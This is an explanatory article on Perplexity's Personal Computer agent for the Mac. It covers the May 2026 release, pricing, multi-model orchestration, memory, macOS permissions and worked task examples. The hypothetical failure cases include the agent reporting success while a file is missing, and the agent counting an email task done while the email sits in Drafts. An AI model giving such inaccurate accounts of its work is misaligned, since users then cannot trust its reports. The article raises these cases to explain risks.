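# Perplexity's Personal Computer for Mac: the May 2026 release and how the agent works

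## The May 2026 release and the product behind it

Personal Computer is an AI agent for the Mac from Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a folder of files or an email program. For example, an agent with access to a cluttered downloads folder can sort the files itself, while a chatbot would suggest a way to sort them. Despite its name, Personal Computer is software. Perplexity makes no hardware, so the user supplies the Mac.

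On Thursday 7 May 2026, Perplexity released a new Mac app that included the Personal Computer agent. The agent had previously been available only on Max, the company's $200-a-month plan. MacRumors reported in *Perplexity's New Mac App Brings Personal Computer to Pro Users* that Pro and Enterprise subscribers now had it too. Pro cost $20 a month, a tenth of the price of Max. On 8 May, Apple World Today published comments from Perplexity's Beejoli Shah and also listed Pro, Max and Enterprise as the plans that included the agent. Perplexity kept its older Mac app available but planned to retire it within weeks.

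### Terms of access

Anyone with a compatible Mac could download the app and use it for ordinary Perplexity questions, conversations and dictation. The agent required a paid plan and used that plan's credits, the unit in which Perplexity charges for the agent's work.

Several outlets blurred this distinction in their headlines. Engadget's *Perplexity opens up its Personal Computer AI assistant to all Mac users* and Thurrott's *Perplexity’s Personal Computer is Now Available for All Mac Users* were both partly right, and both articles qualified the headline further down. Thurrott called the feature free to access, then noted in the next sentence that it still required a subscription.

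Some of the confusion comes from Perplexity's own use of the name. Castellano's help centre article, *What is Personal Computer?*, defines Personal Computer as the whole Mac app. By that definition, a free user who types a question into the app is using Personal Computer. Most reporters use the name for the paid agent inside the app, and in that sense the May release gave free users nothing.

Accounts also differ on whether the list of plans includes Enterprise. Hall's *Perplexity AI app introduces ‘all-new native Mac experience’ for Personal Computer*, on the Apple news site 9to5Mac, and HotHardware's *Perplexity’s Personal Computer AI Agent Is Now Available to All Mac Users* mention only Pro and Max. Enterprise seems to belong on the list, since MacRumors and Apple World Today both include it. The shorter list probably comes from a company announcement addressed to individual subscribers.

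The app runs on any Mac with macOS 14 Sonoma or later. A fast machine brought little benefit, because the demanding computation happened on Perplexity's servers. Users download the app from Perplexity's website as a disk image (DMG). At release, it was not in the Mac App Store, and there was no Windows or Linux version.

Perplexity recommended the Mac mini, a small desktop that can stay on all day to keep the agent running, but HotHardware warned that it was hard to find. Two days before the release, MacRumors had reported that Apple was no longer selling the versions with 32 and 64 gigabytes of memory because of a global memory shortage. Buyers didn't much need those versions for the agent, since it did its heavy work elsewhere.

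### From answer engine to desktop agent

Perplexity became known for its "answer engine", which responds to a question with a written answer drawn from web pages, while a conventional search engine returns a list of links. By early 2026 the industry's attention had moved to agents, especially coding agents and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people often ran on their own Mac mini. In *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*, a Fortune newsletter, Goldman (2026) wrote that some observers had begun to wonder whether Perplexity had lost its way. But according to Techzine, the company had already developed Comet, a web browser with built-in AI, and an agent called Comet Assistant.

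On 25 February Perplexity launched Computer, its cloud agent, for Max subscribers only. Jones (2026) reported the same day in *Perplexity launches 'Computer' super agent* that it could create a website, write a report or generate a dataset. The user describes the finished product and the system works out the steps. A model called the orchestrator divides the job into parts, gives each part to its own sub-agent and assembles the results. In Techzine's example, one sub-agent drafts a document while another collects the data for it. According to Perplexity, a job could run for hours or even months.

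The agent works in a cloud sandbox, an isolated workspace on Perplexity's servers where it can run code and create files without touching the user's machine. It uses outside services such as Gmail and Slack through connectors, which are links to those services that the user has authorised. The agent relies mostly on frontier models, the most capable AI models available, which run in data centres. Perplexity gets most of them from other companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

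That dependence shaped how the company presented the product. "The orchestration is the product. The model is a tool," its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, told Goldman. Perplexity argues that AI models are becoming more specialised, so a complete piece of work needs several of them. The Decoder, in *Perplexity Computer bundles rival AI models into one agentic workflow system*, called this a convenient argument for a company built on other providers' models, but said it could still be true. Jones saw a risk that the models could instead become interchangeable, leaving much less need for a service that chooses between them.

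In the same interview, Srinivas argued that Computer was safer than agents such as OpenClaw because it worked remotely inside a locked-down environment. He said software with broad access to a person's files, passwords and settings was like malware because it could so easily damage data or expose sensitive information.

Two weeks later, on 11 March, Perplexity announced Personal Computer, an agent with access to a person's files, at Ask 2026, its first developer conference, in San Francisco. Hall, in *Perplexity’s Personal Computer is a cloud-based AI agent running on Mac mini*, quoted the company's post, which described "an always on, local merge with Perplexity Computer". The software would run continuously on a Mac mini that the customer provided. It could watch for events and continue working with nobody at the keyboard, according to The Next Web's *Perplexity turns your Mac mini into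 a 24/7 AI agent* (2026). In a demonstration video, the agent put together presentation slides and prepared an email to colleagues, heise online reported in *Perplexity builds "Personal Computer" based on Mac mini*. At first, customers could only join a waitlist, and only the Max plan would include the product.

Perplexity partly addressed Srinivas's earlier objection. The agent would need the user's explicit approval for sensitive actions, keep a log of every session, and have a kill switch that stopped it immediately. Much of the work would also stay on the company's servers. These measures reduce the danger he had described but don't remove it, because an agent that can write to a folder can also damage the files in it.

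The Next Web, citing VentureBeat, put Perplexity's annualised revenue at about $148 million in mid-2025, against an internal target of $656 million for the end of 2026. It judged that the company was counting on Personal Computer and a new enterprise version of Computer to close the gap. That would have been hard with a product available only at $200 a month, so the later move to cheaper plans is unsurprising.

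In mid-March, Perplexity opened Computer, its cloud agent, to subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan, before doing the same with Personal Computer. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter Data Points included the change in the headline of its edition on the San Francisco announcements, *Perplexity Computer hits desktop, mobile, Pro*. Personal Computer was still some weeks from general release, and Perplexity sent out early-access invitations for it at the start of April (TestingCatalog, 2026).

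The first Mac release followed on 16 April. Perplexity's post on X that day, which AppleInsider reproduced, announced a rollout to "all Perplexity Max subscribers and everyone on the waitlist". The Mac mini, originally the centrepiece, was now only recommended. In March, heise online had understood it to be required, but MacRumors' *Perplexity Launches Personal Computer for Mac* (2026) listed any Mac with macOS 14 or later. Hall notes in *Perplexity’s Personal Computer AI assistant feature launches on Mac for subscribers* that the Pro plan included Computer on the web but not the version that could open users' files.

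The release of 7 May ended that arrangement exactly three weeks later. It brought the rebuilt app and wider access, but made fewer changes to the agent itself. Reports of the April release already mention the shortcut that summons the agent (pressing both Command keys), the voice commands, the access to folders and Mac apps, and the remote control from an iPhone.

### How Personal Computer differs from Computer

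Castellano says Personal Computer does everything that Computer, the cloud agent, does and can also access the user's own machine. It can search, read and write files in any Mac folder the user connects. It can operate Mac programs such as Mail, Finder, Messages and Notes. It can also control the Comet browser, which lets it use websites for which Perplexity offers no connector.

HotHardware gives the example of checking a spreadsheet against several web pages. With Computer, the spreadsheet first has to reach Perplexity's servers, through an upload or a connector to wherever it is stored, and the corrected copy then has to come back. With Personal Computer, the user can point the agent at the folder, and the agent can save its corrections there. AppleInsider pointed out that the system can therefore change a person's data as well as summarise it, and can do so in several apps without the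 user stepping in at every stage.

Perplexity calls the product a "personal orchestrator", a term MacRumors reported with the explanation that it "hybridizes local and server environments". The user gives one instruction, and the software determines which parts of the job need the Mac and which can run on servers, assigns each part and combines the results. "Personal" refers to the files, apps and accounts of the one person whose data the agent can reach. Shah described the product more clearly in Apple World Today, saying that Personal Computer "gives that cloud agent access to the local environment where work happens."

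In the May 2026 release, the agent could access and act on the Mac's files and apps, but according to Apple World Today, the planning and execution of heavier tasks happened in a cloud sandbox. Engadget likewise reported that most of the demanding work took place in the cloud. Perplexity's announcement, as Thurrott quoted it, described Computer as running "continuously, autonomously, and locally" on the Mac, then in the next sentence placed much of the activity in a sandbox on Perplexity's servers. Thurrott went on to group the product with self-hosted assistants, and HotHardware wrote that the Mac app takes the system off Perplexity's servers. For this release, that is wrong, or at least badly overstated.

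A local model, in the stricter sense, is a smaller AI model that runs on the user's own machine. Perplexity added such models to the product only later, in a hybrid mode and a local-first mode. Chawake (2026) covered the hybrid mode in September in *Perplexity Hybrid Compute splits AI tasks between your Mac and the cloud*, and Hall (2026) covered the local-first mode in October in *Perplexity’s Computer can now run entirely on your Mac, even offline*.

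### First reception

Readers of the Apple press were mostly wary of giving an AI access to their files. The top-rated comment under MacRumors' report of the May release, with 39 votes, came from a reader who doubted they would ever trust an AI with their whole file system. Another would trust a language model only inside a sandbox, and felt sorry for people who had lost files after giving an AI access to them. The most popular comment in April had joked that the product was a great way to have an AI "hallucinate and delete your files". A few people objected to the language of the launch. One asked whether the May article was "utter gibberish", and a reply compared it to a press release that several AIs had translated back and forth.

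A few dozen votes on a Mac news site are weak evidence of what customers in general thought. These readers were reacting to an announcement, and none of the top-rated comments describes using the product. But the comments do show the unease Perplexity had to overcome to sell it, and some journalists shared that unease. In March, heise online remarked that the product's security still needed review. AppleInsider wrote in April that even with the approvals and logs, users still had to trust an always-on agent with broad access to their machines.

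Engadget was less concerned. It relied on Perplexity's description of the agent's actions as auditable and reversible, and said users might not have to worry too much about losing family photos. Cult of Mac's *New Perplexity AI app opens Personal Computer to all Mac users* acknowledged that such products aim to be safer than OpenClaw, but said independent audits of that claim "remain limited" and advised users to decide beforehand what they were comfortable letting an agent touch.

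## How a request is divided among cloud models

The division of work is easiest to see in a request that needs nothing from the user's Mac, such as this example from Perplexity's help centre article *What is Computer?*. A user asks for research on their company's top five competitors, a comparison of the competitors' prices, a slide deck of the findings and an email that sends the deck to the team.

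### One request from start to finish

In Perplexity's brief description, Computer runs web searches in parallel, builds a comparison table, generates a branded PowerPoint file and sends it from the user's connected Gmail account, without further prompting between steps.

The order depends mostly on what each step needs. The request doesn't name the competitors, so the system first has to choose five companies, using its memory of earlier work, a connected document or a search. Five sub-agents can then research one company each at the same time, because none of them needs another's findings. The system can make the price table only after all five finish, and the slides only after the table is done, although a sub-agent could prepare the layout and branding earlier. The email goes last because it includes the finished deck.

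Suppose, for illustration, that the research takes four minutes per competitor, the table two minutes, the slides five and the email one. A single agent working in order would need 28 minutes to cover five competitors. Five sub-agents researching at once would cut that to 12. Extra sub-agents would then help very little, because eight of those 12 minutes are spent on steps that must be done in sequence. Parallel research saves far more time with fifty competitors than with five.

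Since 4 May, users have been able to check Computer's plan before an expensive job starts. With this feature, called Plan Previews, Computer drafts a structured plan and waits for approval (Zieminski, 2026, *Perplexity Computer in May 2026*). Zieminski, a product manager who uses Computer every week, welcomed it mainly as a way to save credits. Users can also catch mistakes in the plan, such as the wrong five competitors, before the work begins.

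The sub-agents run asynchronously, Techzine reported, so each starts and finishes in its own time. Perplexity says some specialize in areas such as market research or financial analysis, while others coordinate the handoffs. They work in the cloud sandbox, where each task has its own browser and file system, according to The Decoder. In July Perplexity moved all sessions to a new sandbox system called SPACE, which Zieminski describes in a November review, *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027*. SPACE uses small virtual machines called microVMs to keep each session's programs separate.

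Since late July, users have also been able to ask Computer to open a separate session for each part of a job, so they can follow each one while the original session coordinates. Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026), a third-party collection of the company's announcements, lists this feature.

### Which model gets which part

At the February launch, Computer could draw on 19 models, VentureBeat reported. Six of them had set roles:

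| Model | Company | Role at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Planning, delegation and coding |
| Gemini | Google | Deep research |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Recall over long texts and broad web search |
| Grok | xAI | Light tasks that need a fast answer |
| Nano Banana | Google | Images |
| Veo 3.1 | Google | Video |

Opus also chose the model for each subtask, according to the launch text in The Tech Outlook's *Perplexity introduces Perplexity Computer*. Gemini could apparently delegate too, since Pulse 2.0's *Perplexity Launches Computer* says it did deep research and created sub-agents. If so, it could split a research subtask into smaller ones. In the competitor example, Opus would handle the plan and any code behind the table, Gemini or GPT-5.2 would do the research, and Nano Banana would make any pictures for the slides.

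The launch reports don't specify roles for the other 13 models. VentureBeat reported that Perplexity runs Chinese open-source models in its own US data centres, and some of the 13 were presumably among these.

On 4 May, three days before the new Mac app came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 replaced Claude Opus 4.7 as the default orchestrator. Opus 4.7 had replaced Opus 4.6, so Computer had used three orchestrators in 68 days. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 also became the default for making and editing images. Zieminski noted that users could still choose Opus for hard reasoning, and said she wanted to do so.

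Over the summer, Perplexity added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, as well as Grok 4.6, as options. In August it made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra the default model for sub-agents and GPT-5.6 Luna the main model for scheduled jobs. In September it gave eligible Pro and Max subscribers access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for both main tasks and sub-agents. In October it moved Computer's lightest setting to GPT-6.1 Sol, the latest assignment in Releasebot's collection, which runs to 6 November.

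That setting belongs to Effort Mode, which Perplexity introduced in September. The user picks Light, Standard, High or Ultra, and Perplexity chooses the model and how much reasoning it does. A fifth option, Custom, lets the user choose both. According to Zieminski's review, the control had reached the web and mobile apps by November but was still missing from the desktop apps, including the Mac app.

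At launch, users could assign individual subtasks to particular models. Since July, they have also been able to change the orchestrator between turns of the same task, for example to plan with an expensive model and make small corrections with a cheap one.

Most people will probably keep the default models, which Perplexity can change at any time. A reader of Zieminski's May post warned that prompts in a workflow built around the quirks of Opus could quietly stop working if the default moves to GPT-5.5. The reader advised locking in the model as well as the workflow.

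Perplexity has announced roles and defaults, but not the criteria for automatically matching a subtask to a model, or how often the match turns out to be right. It also hasn't explained how much price affects the choice, and prices differ a great deal between models. In August the company reported that Grok 4.6 had equalled Claude Fable 5 on WANDR, Perplexity's own benchmark for broad research, at $7.58 per task against $20.30. A router that gave cost a lot of weight would often choose differently from one based only on quality, and a user couldn't easily tell which kind they had.

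### Searches written as code

In the competitor example, most of the repetitive work is research. Perplexity described a new way to do this research, called Search as Code, in an article dated 1 June in the reference list of *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026). It began adding the method to Computer around then, a few weeks after the Mac release.

An agent normally writes a query, reads the results and writes the next query. Every result, useful or not, takes up part of the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. With Search as Code, the model writes a short Python program to run the search. The Decoder's *Perplexity's "Search as Code" lets AI models write their own search pipelines* describes how the program runs in a sandbox and calls ready-made functions that retrieve pages, filter them, remove duplicates and rank what remains. The model receives only the results the program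 returns.

For the five competitors, one program could search for all five pricing pages at once, discard old or duplicate pages and return the passages that contain prices. The model would then read only a few short extracts and could focus on questions that need judgement, such as whether two companies' "business" plans are comparable.

In a more ambitious demonstration, Perplexity asked an agent to find 200 critical software vulnerabilities published between 2023 and 2025 and, for each, the vendor's official notice, the affected product and the version that fixed the problem. The model wrote a three-stage program. The program first ran searches suited to the way particular vendors, such as Mozilla and Google, format their notices. It then looked for gaps in the findings and searched again to fill them, and finally checked that each vulnerability, product and fix belonged together. Perplexity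 said this took 85% fewer tokens (the small units of text that models process) than its standard method.

Other researchers had already tried something similar in *BrowseMaster* (2025), where a model wrote code that could run many searches at once. When they asked a model to write all the code itself, the programs often failed because web pages come in so many formats, so they gave it three standard functions to build on. Perplexity's ready-made search functions serve much the same purpose.

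Outsiders can't inspect all of Perplexity's version because its public developer software omits much of it. In *OpenSAC*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) built an open-source equivalent and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They compared it with Codex's built-in web search on 169 difficult fact-finding questions. The code-writing version took 30% less time and used 38% fewer tokens. It also got 85% of the answers right, against 82% for the built-in search, but that difference could easily be chance. There were 14 questions that only the code-writing version answered correctly and nine that only the built-in search did. On 166 tasks that required collecting larger sets of information, the code-writing version was again about 30% faster, but its results were slightly worse.

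The approach seems to save time, at least in this imitation of Perplexity's system. It's unclear how much of the saving comes from the code, because the two versions also used different search tools.

### Memory across sessions

The competitor request doesn't specify who the competitors are, who is on the team or what the company's slides look like. Computer can fill some of these gaps from memory, because it stores preferences and context from earlier conversations and carries them into new sessions.

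In July, Perplexity expanded this into a system called Brain. It builds a private record from the user's sessions, files, connected services and past decisions, and updates it overnight. By the end of the month, it was writing wiki pages about the people, projects and preferences that matter to the user. Each new session starts with a catalogue of those pages, so the agent can open the relevant ones. Each memory links to its source, and the user can delete any memory.

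Perplexity reported that in its own tests, Brain made answers 25% more correct and cut costs by 13% on tasks with earlier context to draw on. The company didn't explain in its release notes how it scored correctness. Brain was at first mainly a feature for Max subscribers, but by November Perplexity had turned it on for free in every Project (its name for a shared workspace).

A mistake in memory can also affect later tasks. If Brain holds last year's list of competitors, later comparisons may cover the wrong companies. Users can follow the links to sources to check for such mistakes, but the links don't help if nobody follows them.

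A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so Computer summarises the older parts of very long conversations. Since November it has done this in the background, which Perplexity says cut the pauses for summaries by 94%. A summary always loses some detail, so an instruction that matters late in a long job is worth repeating.

### When a subtask fails

When Computer runs into a problem, it creates more sub-agents to deal with it, Techzine reported. If one pricing page won't load, for instance, a new sub-agent might look for the same prices elsewhere. VentureBeat was told that the system checks in with the user only when it needs input. If the user's credits run out, the task pauses until there are more.

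Some failures, such as a program crashing, are easy to detect. Perplexity reported in August that two rounds of updates to Search as Code had raised its "execution reliability" from 81.9% to 92.6%. The company didn't define the term, but if it means the share of programs that run properly, about one in 14 still failed after the updates.

A wrong answer that looks right is more troublesome. Suppose a sub-agent finds a competitor's old price on a page that loads normally. Nothing crashes, so the orchestrator has no obvious reason to repeat the search, and the old price goes into the table, the slides and the email. Dividing the work adds more places for such errors. If each of the five sub-agents has a 95% chance of finding the right price, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five prices are right is about 77%.

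In July, Perplexity added Check Sources, a feature that compares the claims in an answer with the sources it cites. It should catch a price that doesn't appear on the cited page, but it may miss an outdated price that does.

### The argument over many models

Perplexity justifies using so many models by arguing that they are good at different things. At a press briefing around the launch, one of its executives called Claude Opus 4.6 "a terrible writer" but praised its coding. According to the company's figures, two models handled more than 90% of its business customers' tasks in January 2025, but by December no model handled more than 25%.

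These figures are limited evidence that customers want variety, because the executives said that Perplexity's own routing had caused part of the shift. There were also many more models to choose from, with a new frontier model arriving every 17.5 days on average in 2025. Srinivas gave better evidence when he told Fortune (2026) that more than half of Perplexity's enterprise users already picked several models in a single working day.

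By April the company was putting the argument more carefully. In *The Computer, Reinvented*, a talk by Perplexity's deputy chief technology officer, Ma (2026) said that the models' intelligence was converging while their performance on particular tasks was diverging. Both can be true if, for example, one model scores 80 on coding and 60 on writing, and another has the scores reversed. Each averages 70 on an even mix of work. A router that always chose the stronger model would average 80, while one that chose at random would average 70. The value of a router therefore depends on how often it chooses well, and Perplexity hasn't published that figure.

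Jones feared that models might become interchangeable, which would hurt Perplexity. Even then, a router could save money by picking the cheapest model that was good enough, as the comparison between Grok 4.6 and Fable 5 suggests. That would be a more modest service than assembling a team of specialists, and customers might expect to pay less for it.

The defaults since May also fit poorly with the idea of a team of specialists, because the new orchestrator, the image model, the standard sub-agent, and the models for scheduled jobs and Light effort all came from OpenAI. Computer still offers models from several companies, but a user who keeps the defaults may get much less variety than the launch suggested.

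OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply models to Perplexity but also sell their own agents. VentureBeat warned that they could restrict a competitor's access to their models or give it worse service. Srinivas said he wasn't worried, and that Anthropic and Google had congratulated him on the launch. Perplexity's best protection is probably its ability to switch models. In May it replaced an Anthropic orchestrator with an OpenAI one, and users could keep using the same product. Switching protects it much less if several suppliers raise prices or tighten their terms at once.

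Using many models also makes it harder to know who handles the user's data. Computer's router may send parts of a confidential contract to several model providers, whereas a single-company agent sends it to one, and the user may not know in advance which providers will receive it. Their terms can also differ. For example, access to GPT-6 Astra depends partly on whether an account meets certain data-retention conditions. Perplexity runs the Chinese open-source models itself in the United States, so it does not need to send the data to their developers.

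Users can reduce the uncertainty by choosing models by hand, but this is less convenient. Nuñez (2026) reported in *Your files stay put* that since September they have also been able to give sensitive steps to a model on the Mac itself. Since November, company administrators have been able to set a default effort level and limit which levels employees see, but these settings don't override a model that an employee has chosen under Custom.

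## How the agent works with files and apps on the Mac

The Mac app lets Perplexity's cloud agent read and change things on the user's Mac, such as a spreadsheet in a folder, a list in Notes or a thread in Messages. Many everyday jobs start with something like this. The competitor research could run entirely on Perplexity's servers because it used nothing on the Mac.

### Connecting a folder

The user first chooses which folders to connect. According to AppleInsider, the agent can search, read, write and rename files in those folders. For example, if a user asks it to add the end date of the lease they signed in spring to a list of deadlines in another file, the agent has to search for the lease, read the date and write it to the list.

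Perplexity hasn't explained how the search works. It matters because a search of file names alone would miss a lease saved as "scan0042.pdf".

It's also unclear how the agent writes files. Castellano says it writes them directly, but MacRumors reported that it creates them in a secure sandbox. These could both be true if the agent builds a new file in the cloud sandbox and the Mac app then saves a copy in the connected folder. Renaming or moving an existing file has to happen on the Mac, because the file is there. Perplexity doesn't explain how files pass between the sandbox and the Mac, so a user who asks for changes to a spreadsheet can't be sure whether the new version will replace the original, and it's safer to ask for a copy.

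### Starting a task

Pressing both Command keys opens a floating task bar over the current app, where the user types or speaks a request. The bar also suggests quick actions based on which apps are open, according to Gadget Hacks' *Perplexity Personal Computer for Mac Explained*.

MacRumors reported that the agent can "see" active apps, which could mean several things. Any Mac program can find out which app is in front, but it needs special permission to read the text in that app's window or to take a picture of it. Perplexity hasn't disclosed which of these the agent does when the bar opens. This context lets the user say "reply to this" without describing the email, but if two emails are open, the agent may pick the wrong one.

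The app has to detect when the user presses the two Command keys while working in another program. Apple's *Change Privacy & Security settings on Mac* lists the Input Monitoring permission for this, although an app with the broader Accessibility permission usually doesn't need it.

Voice commands need access to the microphone. Perplexity's help article doesn't specify whether the Mac or a server turns the speech into text. Surnames and file names are easy to mishear, so it's better to type them.

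### Three ways to operate another app

macOS keeps apps largely separate, so a program that wants to send an email through Mail has to use one of the routes the system provides.

Scripting is the tidiest method. Some apps accept commands from other programs, often written in AppleScript, Apple's scripting language. A script can tell Mail to create a message with a recipient and attachment, then send it. This is fast and exact, and it doesn't depend on where anything appears on the screen. But each developer decides which commands to offer. Mail and Finder offer many, while Slack offers almost none. Messages lets a script send a text but not read old ones. In Notes, scripts have traditionally been able to read the items in a checklist but not whether they are ticked. Scripting needs the Automation permission, which macOS requests separately for each app the script controls.

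The accessibility interface covers many more apps. Apple built it for tools such as VoiceOver, which reads the screen aloud to people who can't see it. It presents a window as a tree of labelled parts, such as a text field and its contents or a button called "Send". A program can find the button by its label and press it, even if the window has moved. How well this works depends on how well the app's developer labelled the parts. An icon without a label may appear only as "button", and the canvas of a drawing program may appear as one blank area. A program needs the Accessibility permission to use this interface.

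Screenshots with simulated clicks work on almost anything visible. The program takes a screenshot, an AI model locates the button, and the program clicks there. It then takes another screenshot to check the result. This is usually the slowest method, because nearly every action needs a new screenshot and another run of the model. It's also the easiest to disrupt, because if a notification covers the button just before the click, the program clicks the notification instead. The screenshots require permission to record the screen, which the user controls, according to Apple's *Control access to screen and system audio recording on Mac*. The clicks require Accessibility permission.

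An agent can combine all three, for example by using scripts for Mail, the accessibility interface for Slack and screenshots when nothing else works.

### What Personal Computer uses

Perplexity has only partly explained how the agent controls Mac apps. Its set-up instructions ask for the Accessibility permission, which the agent uses to control the Mac, according to heise online's *Perplexity Personal Computer for Mac now testable*. Pressing buttons by their labels and clicking on positions in a screenshot both need this permission, so it is unclear which method the agent uses. MacRumors reports that the agent can work across any Mac app, which suggests that it doesn't rely on scripts alone.

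Castellano's article doesn't explain how the agent works with any of the apps it lists. One of them is Slack, where the agent could also use a connector instead of the Mac app.

OpenAI's equivalent for Messages, a ChatGPT plugin, suggests what such access can require. Sataua (2026) reported in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that the plugin needs permission for AppleScript, Accessibility and Full Disk Access. OpenAI said it used existing macOS features, with no special interface from Apple. Perplexity may well do something similar, but it hasn't confirmed this.

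Only a set-up guide from Times of AI, a third-party site, lists Full Disk Access as a requirement for Personal Computer. The table gives what each permission would allow and the evidence that Personal Computer requests it.

| macOS permission | What the agent could do with it | Does Personal Computer request it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Read and operate other apps' windows | Yes, according to heise online and Times of AI |
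| Files and Folders | Use files in particular locations | Undisclosed, but users do choose folders |
| Full Disk Access | Read all files, including Mail and Messages data | Yes, according to Times of AI only |
| Automation | Send script commands to other apps | Undisclosed |
| Screen & System Audio Recording | Take screenshots | Undisclosed |
| Input Monitoring | Notice the Command keys in other apps | Undisclosed, and possibly unnecessary |
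| Microphone | Hear voice commands | Undisclosed, but voice commands need it |

If Times of AI is right that the Perplexity app has Full Disk Access, macOS would let it read every file on the machine. Only Perplexity's own software would keep the agent to the folders the user chose.

Gadget Hacks complained in April that Perplexity hadn't publicly explained the scope of these permissions or how to revoke them. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* says users can switch off an app's access in the same list where they granted it. Apple also warns that this access exposes contacts, calendars and other information, so users should grant it only to apps they know and trust.

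The Privacy & Security settings can also fill some of the gaps in the table. If Perplexity appears under Automation, for example, the app has asked to control other apps by script. An entry there doesn't show how often the agent uses that method.

### Where the work happened in May

In the May design, the Mac provided access to files and apps, and Perplexity's servers did the heavy computing. According to MacTech (2026), the purpose was "to preserve compute and resources".

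Perplexity hasn't published how the Mac app and its servers communicate, but the basic process follows from the design. The app collects information such as a list of file names or the text of a note and sends it to the servers. A model there chooses the next action and sends back an instruction. The app carries it out and reports the result, and the model chooses again. A long task may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

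In the May release, the Mac only had to open files, move them and press buttons, so an old machine was enough. The required macOS 14 runs on some Macs from 2018. The requirements rose sharply in October, when a local-first mode let the model itself run on the Mac. For that mode, Perplexity recommended an Apple silicon Mac with at least 36 gigabytes of memory (Voorhees, 2026, *Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents*).

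In May, the agent was "local" only in that it could reach files and apps on the Mac. Perplexity didn't define which tasks counted as heavy, so the Mac app may have handled some simple steps itself. But any step that needed a language model depended on remote servers. If the internet connection failed partway through a job, the files would still be on the Mac, but the agent couldn't decide what to do with them until the connection returned.

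### Example: a to-do list in Notes

Perplexity's main example for the Mac app was a to-do list. In the company's description, quoted in Thurrott's *Perplexity Releases Personal Computer for Mac*, the user presses both Command keys in Notes and asks the agent to do the list. The agent reads the list, works out how to do each task, and carries it out using local files, iMessage, email, connected apps and the web. Gadget Hacks noted that the demonstrations all came from the company and nobody had independently verified them.

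Perplexity doesn't list the job's individual steps, so the following is a plausible reconstruction for a list with three items: "send Maria the signed lease", "text Dan the new time for Thursday" and "find a plumber who works Saturdays".

**Reading the list.** The Mac app reads the open note and sends its text to the servers, without changing anything on the Mac. If the app reads the note through a script, the text may not show which items the user has ticked, so Maria could get the lease twice. A screenshot would show the ticks, but only for the part of the list on the screen.

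**Planning.** The orchestrator, which runs on the servers, reads the three items and decides what each one requires. Nothing on the Mac has changed yet. The most likely mistake at this stage is misjudging how far to go, such as booking a plumber when the user only wanted a name.

Suppose a user asks the agent to email the signed lease to Maria. The agent searches the connected folders and finds two signed leases, one from this year and one from last year. It also has to find Maria's address, and there may be more than one Maria. A model on the servers chooses the file and the recipient, and the Mac app then creates an email in Mail, attaches the lease and sends it. If the model chooses wrongly, the wrong document could be sent, or it could go to the wrong person. Perplexity says sensitive actions need the user's approval, so the user may get a chance to check the file and the recipient before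 the email is sent.

To text Dan, the agent needs the new time, which isn't in the note, so it has to look in Calendar or earlier messages. Calendar may still show the old time. A model on the servers has to decide whether it has enough information or should ask the user. If it guesses wrong, the Mac texts Dan the wrong time, and nobody may notice until Thursday.

To find a plumber, a sub-agent can search the web from the cloud, using nothing on the Mac except perhaps the user's location. A model on the servers chooses from the results. Nothing on the Mac changes unless the agent saves the plumber's name, for example in the note. The main risk is that an old web page lists the wrong opening hours.

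Perplexity's description doesn't mention ticking off finished items on a to-do list. If the user asks for that, the Mac app has to report which actions succeeded, a model on the servers determines which items count as done, and the app then changes the note. The model could easily count an email task as done while the email is still in Drafts.

The three errands don't depend on one another, so sub-agents could plan them at the same time. Carrying them out may be slower because a Mac has only one pointer. If the agent works by clicking on the screen, it can't click in Mail and Messages at once.

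### Example: a cluttered Downloads folder

Perplexity also suggests using the agent to tidy a messy folder. Thurrott says it can sort files into sub-folders by project, and Engadget's *Perplexity brings its Personal Computer AI assistant to Mac* says it can give them sensible names.

This job is technically simpler than the to-do list. A program with access to a folder can move the files itself, so the agent doesn't need to operate another app, even Finder. Again, Perplexity hasn't published the steps, but the work would probably go roughly like this:

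| Step | What the agent reads | Where the decision happens | What changes on the Mac | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the folder | Nothing yet | On the Mac, by the user | The app gains access to Downloads | The user connects their whole home folder |
| List the files | Names, types, sizes and dates | On the servers | Nothing | A name like "document (3).pdf" reveals little |
| Open unclear files | The contents of some files | On the servers | Nothing | The model misreads a poor scan |
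| Plan the folders | The list and any contents it has read | On the servers | Nothing | Two clients with similar names become one project |
| Rename and move the files | The plan and any names already in use | On the servers, in the plan | Files get new names and locations | One file overwrites another |
| Check the result | The new list of files | On the servers | Nothing | The agent reports success but a file is missing |

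The agent is more likely to sort files properly if it reads all of them, but this uses more credits and sends more of the user's documents to the servers. Relying on file names is faster but requires more guessing. Perplexity hasn't disclosed how the agent chooses between these approaches.

Renaming files can overwrite some of them. A bank might call every monthly statement "statement.pdf", and the browser adds a number to each new copy so that the names differ. An agent that renames all 12 to "Bank statement 2026.pdf" has to notice that the names clash. Finder normally asks before replacing a file, but some basic commands that programs use to move files don't. Moving a file can also break a link to it. For instance, a presentation that plays a video from Downloads may not find the video once it has been moved.

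Even an agent that sorts files with 98% accuracy will put six out of 300 in the wrong folder. Those six may be harder to find than before, because they have new names and the user doesn't know which files were misplaced.

A user can guard against much of this by asking for a list of every old and new name and location before the agent moves anything. The user can then spot name clashes before they cause harm. Afterwards, the user can use the list to check that all 300 files are still there and put back any that went to the wrong place. Perplexity says the agent's actions are reversible, but someone still has to notice that a move was wrong.

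## How it reaches web services and keeps working in the background

Many jobs also involve a web service, such as Gmail, Salesforce or a supplier's ordering site. The agent reaches these through connectors or, if a service has none, by operating its website in Comet.

### Connectors

Most large web services have an API, an interface that lets other software request data or actions in a fixed format. Connectors use these APIs. According to Perplexity, the user sets up the Gmail and Google Calendar connector by clicking Enable in the settings and logging in to Google. Google then issues a digital key for that account, so Perplexity doesn't need the password. To add a meeting to the calendar, the agent sends Google a request with the title, date and time, and gets back a confirmation or an error.

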